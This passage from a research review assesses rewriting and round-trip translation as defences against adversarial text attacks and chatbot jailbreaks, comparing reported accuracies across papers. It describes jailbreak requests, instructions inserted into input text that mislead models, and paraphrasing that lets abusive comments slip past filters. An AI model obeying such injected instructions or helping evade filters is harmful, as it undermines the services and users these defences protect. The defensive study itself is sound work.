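Jiang and colleagues report that the GPT-4o vote improved clean accuracy on SST-2 from 91.70% to 92.06%. The percentages fit a test set of 277 reviews, so the improvement amounts to one more review classified correctly. On AG News, the vote lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, and by 4.3 to 5.4 points in the paper's other experiments on that dataset, where the classifiers contained planted triggers. Given these losses, the vote's gains on attacked news items offset its losses on clean ones when TextFooler attacks make up about 3% to 7% of all items.

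The GPT-2 models lower clean accuracy more, by 5.8 points on AG News. They break even when about 8% of inputs are TextFooler attacks, or about 12% are TextBugger attacks. That loss may be acceptable if a service can't send its users' texts to another company.

#### An uneven comparison

The GPT-4o vote beats ATINTER by 55 points under TextFooler on SST-2, but the two systems were probably tested differently. ATINTER's SST-2 figures here are all within about two points of those that Gupta and colleagues reported for attacks on the complete system, whereas GPT-4o rewrote texts that the attacks had already altered. If the ATINTER figures come from adaptive attacks and the GPT-4o figures from static ones, the table can't show which rewriter is better.

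Static tests on SST-2 have overstated the benefit of rewriting before. In the tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues, machine translation recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to saved TextFooler texts, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o vote. Translation recovered none of the lost accuracy once TextFooler could see its effect. GPT-4o's wording may vary more between runs, which would make the attacker's search harder. *Reformulation is All You Need* describes its framework as adaptive but reports no test in which the attacker can see the effect of the rewriting.

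The choice of attacks also favours rewriting. All four use misspellings, synonyms or both, which tend to produce odd wording. The paper includes neither BAE nor CLARE, whose substitutes fit the sentence better.

### Translating chatbot prompts

*Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2024) uses round-trip translation to protect chatbots rather than classifiers. The attacks are requests worded to get harmful help that a chatbot would normally refuse. The defence translates each request through three languages unrelated to English, then back into English. The result tends to use plainer, more common words, which can make a disguised purpose easier for the chatbot to recognise.

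Across four chatbots, round-trip translation stopped about 70% of the harmful requests that had previously worked. On Vicuna, one of the four, the success rate of these requests fell from 98% to 52% when they were translated through one randomly chosen language, and to 26% when they were translated through three unrelated languages.

Translation also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems (87%) in their original wording but only 357 (71%) after translation. About one in six previously correct answers was lost, though Yung and colleagues call this a "promising low impact". Maths problems are a strict test because a single changed number or relation can spoil the answer. A chatbot constantly has to handle such details, whereas a sentiment classifier can often ignore them.

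These requests, too, were written without translation in mind. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a similar defence, which paraphrases users' queries before a system searches its documents, and found that it gave little protection once the attacker prepared for paraphrasing.

### What a fluent rewrite can get wrong

A rewrite can read smoothly and still contain the attacker's words. In one news item that Moraffah and colleagues tested, TextFooler had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". GPT-3.5 wrote a new, grammatical sentence but kept the altered phrase. The classifier still returned the correct label, science, perhaps because the prompt had asked for a sentence that fitted that label.

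#### Changed facts and opinions

In another of their examples, the rewrite gets the correct label but misstates the facts. The original item said that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After TextFooler altered the item, GPT-3.5 rewrote it to say that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier labelled the rewrite as business with 99.9% confidence, so the mistake doesn't show in the accuracy figures.

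A rewriter can also mistake a writer's opinion for an attacker's change. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to repair texts and explain each change. One attacked review described a touching film with an unbelievable ending and concluded "except for that, I hate the movie". The model changed "hate" to "love", explaining that "hate" contradicted the rest of the review. Elsewhere, it deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable sentence for the same reason.

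Both changes restored the original opinion, but people do write contradictory reviews, and this rewriter would make those consistent too. Guan and colleagues report no results on clean texts. On SST-2, the rewriter lowered PromptAttack's success rate from 56.0% to 40.9%, a smaller drop than LLAMOS achieved with an older model.

Readers may trust such a rewriter more than they should. In 29 of 40 cases (72.5%), at least one of two annotators would have trusted the system on similar texts. But all 40 cases were successful repairs, so the annotators never saw a convincing explanation of an incorrect repair.

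Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found in *From Insight to Exploit* that language models often neutralise hateful intent when they paraphrase. An abuse filter that reads the paraphrase then receives a polite version of an abusive comment and lets it through, even if no attacker has altered the text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) steers its rewriter towards harmless wording by showing it examples of safe text. This suits its purpose of cleaning up training data, but in front of an abuse filter it would remove the abuse the filter is meant to detect.

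#### Instructions inside the text

A prompted rewriter processes its instructions and the user's text in the same way, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has inserted in the text. The papers on rewriting don't measure how often this happens. Sultana and colleagues measured it for language models used as classifiers, and found that inserted instructions misled Llama-3-70B between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the task, but misled GPT-4o at most 6% of the time. A rewriter built on a model like Llama-3-70B would probably be as vulnerable. ATINTER avoids this risk because it was trained on pairs of texts and doesn't take written instructions.

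#### Added cost

ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a retrained classifier. The GPT-4o vote needs three complete rewrites and three runs of the classifier. Guan and colleagues say their system is too slow for services that handle many texts in real time.

### When the language model could label the text itself

A service that sends every text to GPT-4o for rewriting could ask GPT-4o for the label instead. That takes one request, and the answer is a word or two instead of a new text.

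Recent language models handle simple substitutions well. Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. PromptAttack, which had fooled GPT-3.5 on more than half of the SST-2 reviews, succeeded against these models at most 1.2% of the time, though on different tasks. In September 2026, *JevAdvBench* reported that synonym swaps and similar edits "barely move" Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions.

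In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), replacing an emotion word changed GPT-4o's answer in two of seven cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in three of eight. These samples are far too small to give a reliable failure rate.

Tests that don't search for damaging edits are weak evidence of how a classifier would fare against a determined attacker. *FLUKE* (2025) found that minor spelling changes altered 4% of BERT's sentiment labels and none of GPT-5's. Despite BERT's low rate, TextFooler, which does search for damaging edits, can fool it on most reviews, so GPT-5's result doesn't show that it would resist such an attack.

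Attacks that rewrite the whole text are much more successful against language models. When Sultana and colleagues used a language model to adapt each text to the classifier's responses, their main attack fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 52% of spam messages, 65% of false claims, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hate speech. Paraphrasing these texts before classification restored the correct label for only 1% to 25% of them, depending on the task.

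Some of those successes may not be real errors. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive and that the rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links. A language model, not people, checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) proposes a rewriter that targets complicated sentences and hedging, because general-purpose rewriters mostly target changes to individual words. Another option is to give the classifying model more compute at inference time. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that this made OpenAI's o1 models more robust to many kinds of attack, but not all.

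Whether to drop the rewriter depends first on how well the language model does the task itself when there is no attack. In the LLAMOS tests, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 92.4% for BERT in Gupta and colleagues' tests. But on judging how two sentences relate, GPT-3.5 scored 66% to 72%, compared with 83.5% for BERT. Current models are much stronger, so they should match a trained classifier on more tasks.

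A separate classifier still makes sense when its labels are hard to describe in a prompt, such as a company's own complaint categories, or when the texts have to stay on the company's computers. A small local rewriter such as ATINTER or the GPT-2 models can then protect it. In other cases, the useful comparison is between the rewriter with its classifier and the same language model labelling the same attacked texts directly. Neither Moraffah and colleagues nor *Reformulation is All You Need* reports this comparison, though both had the model and texts needed to make it.
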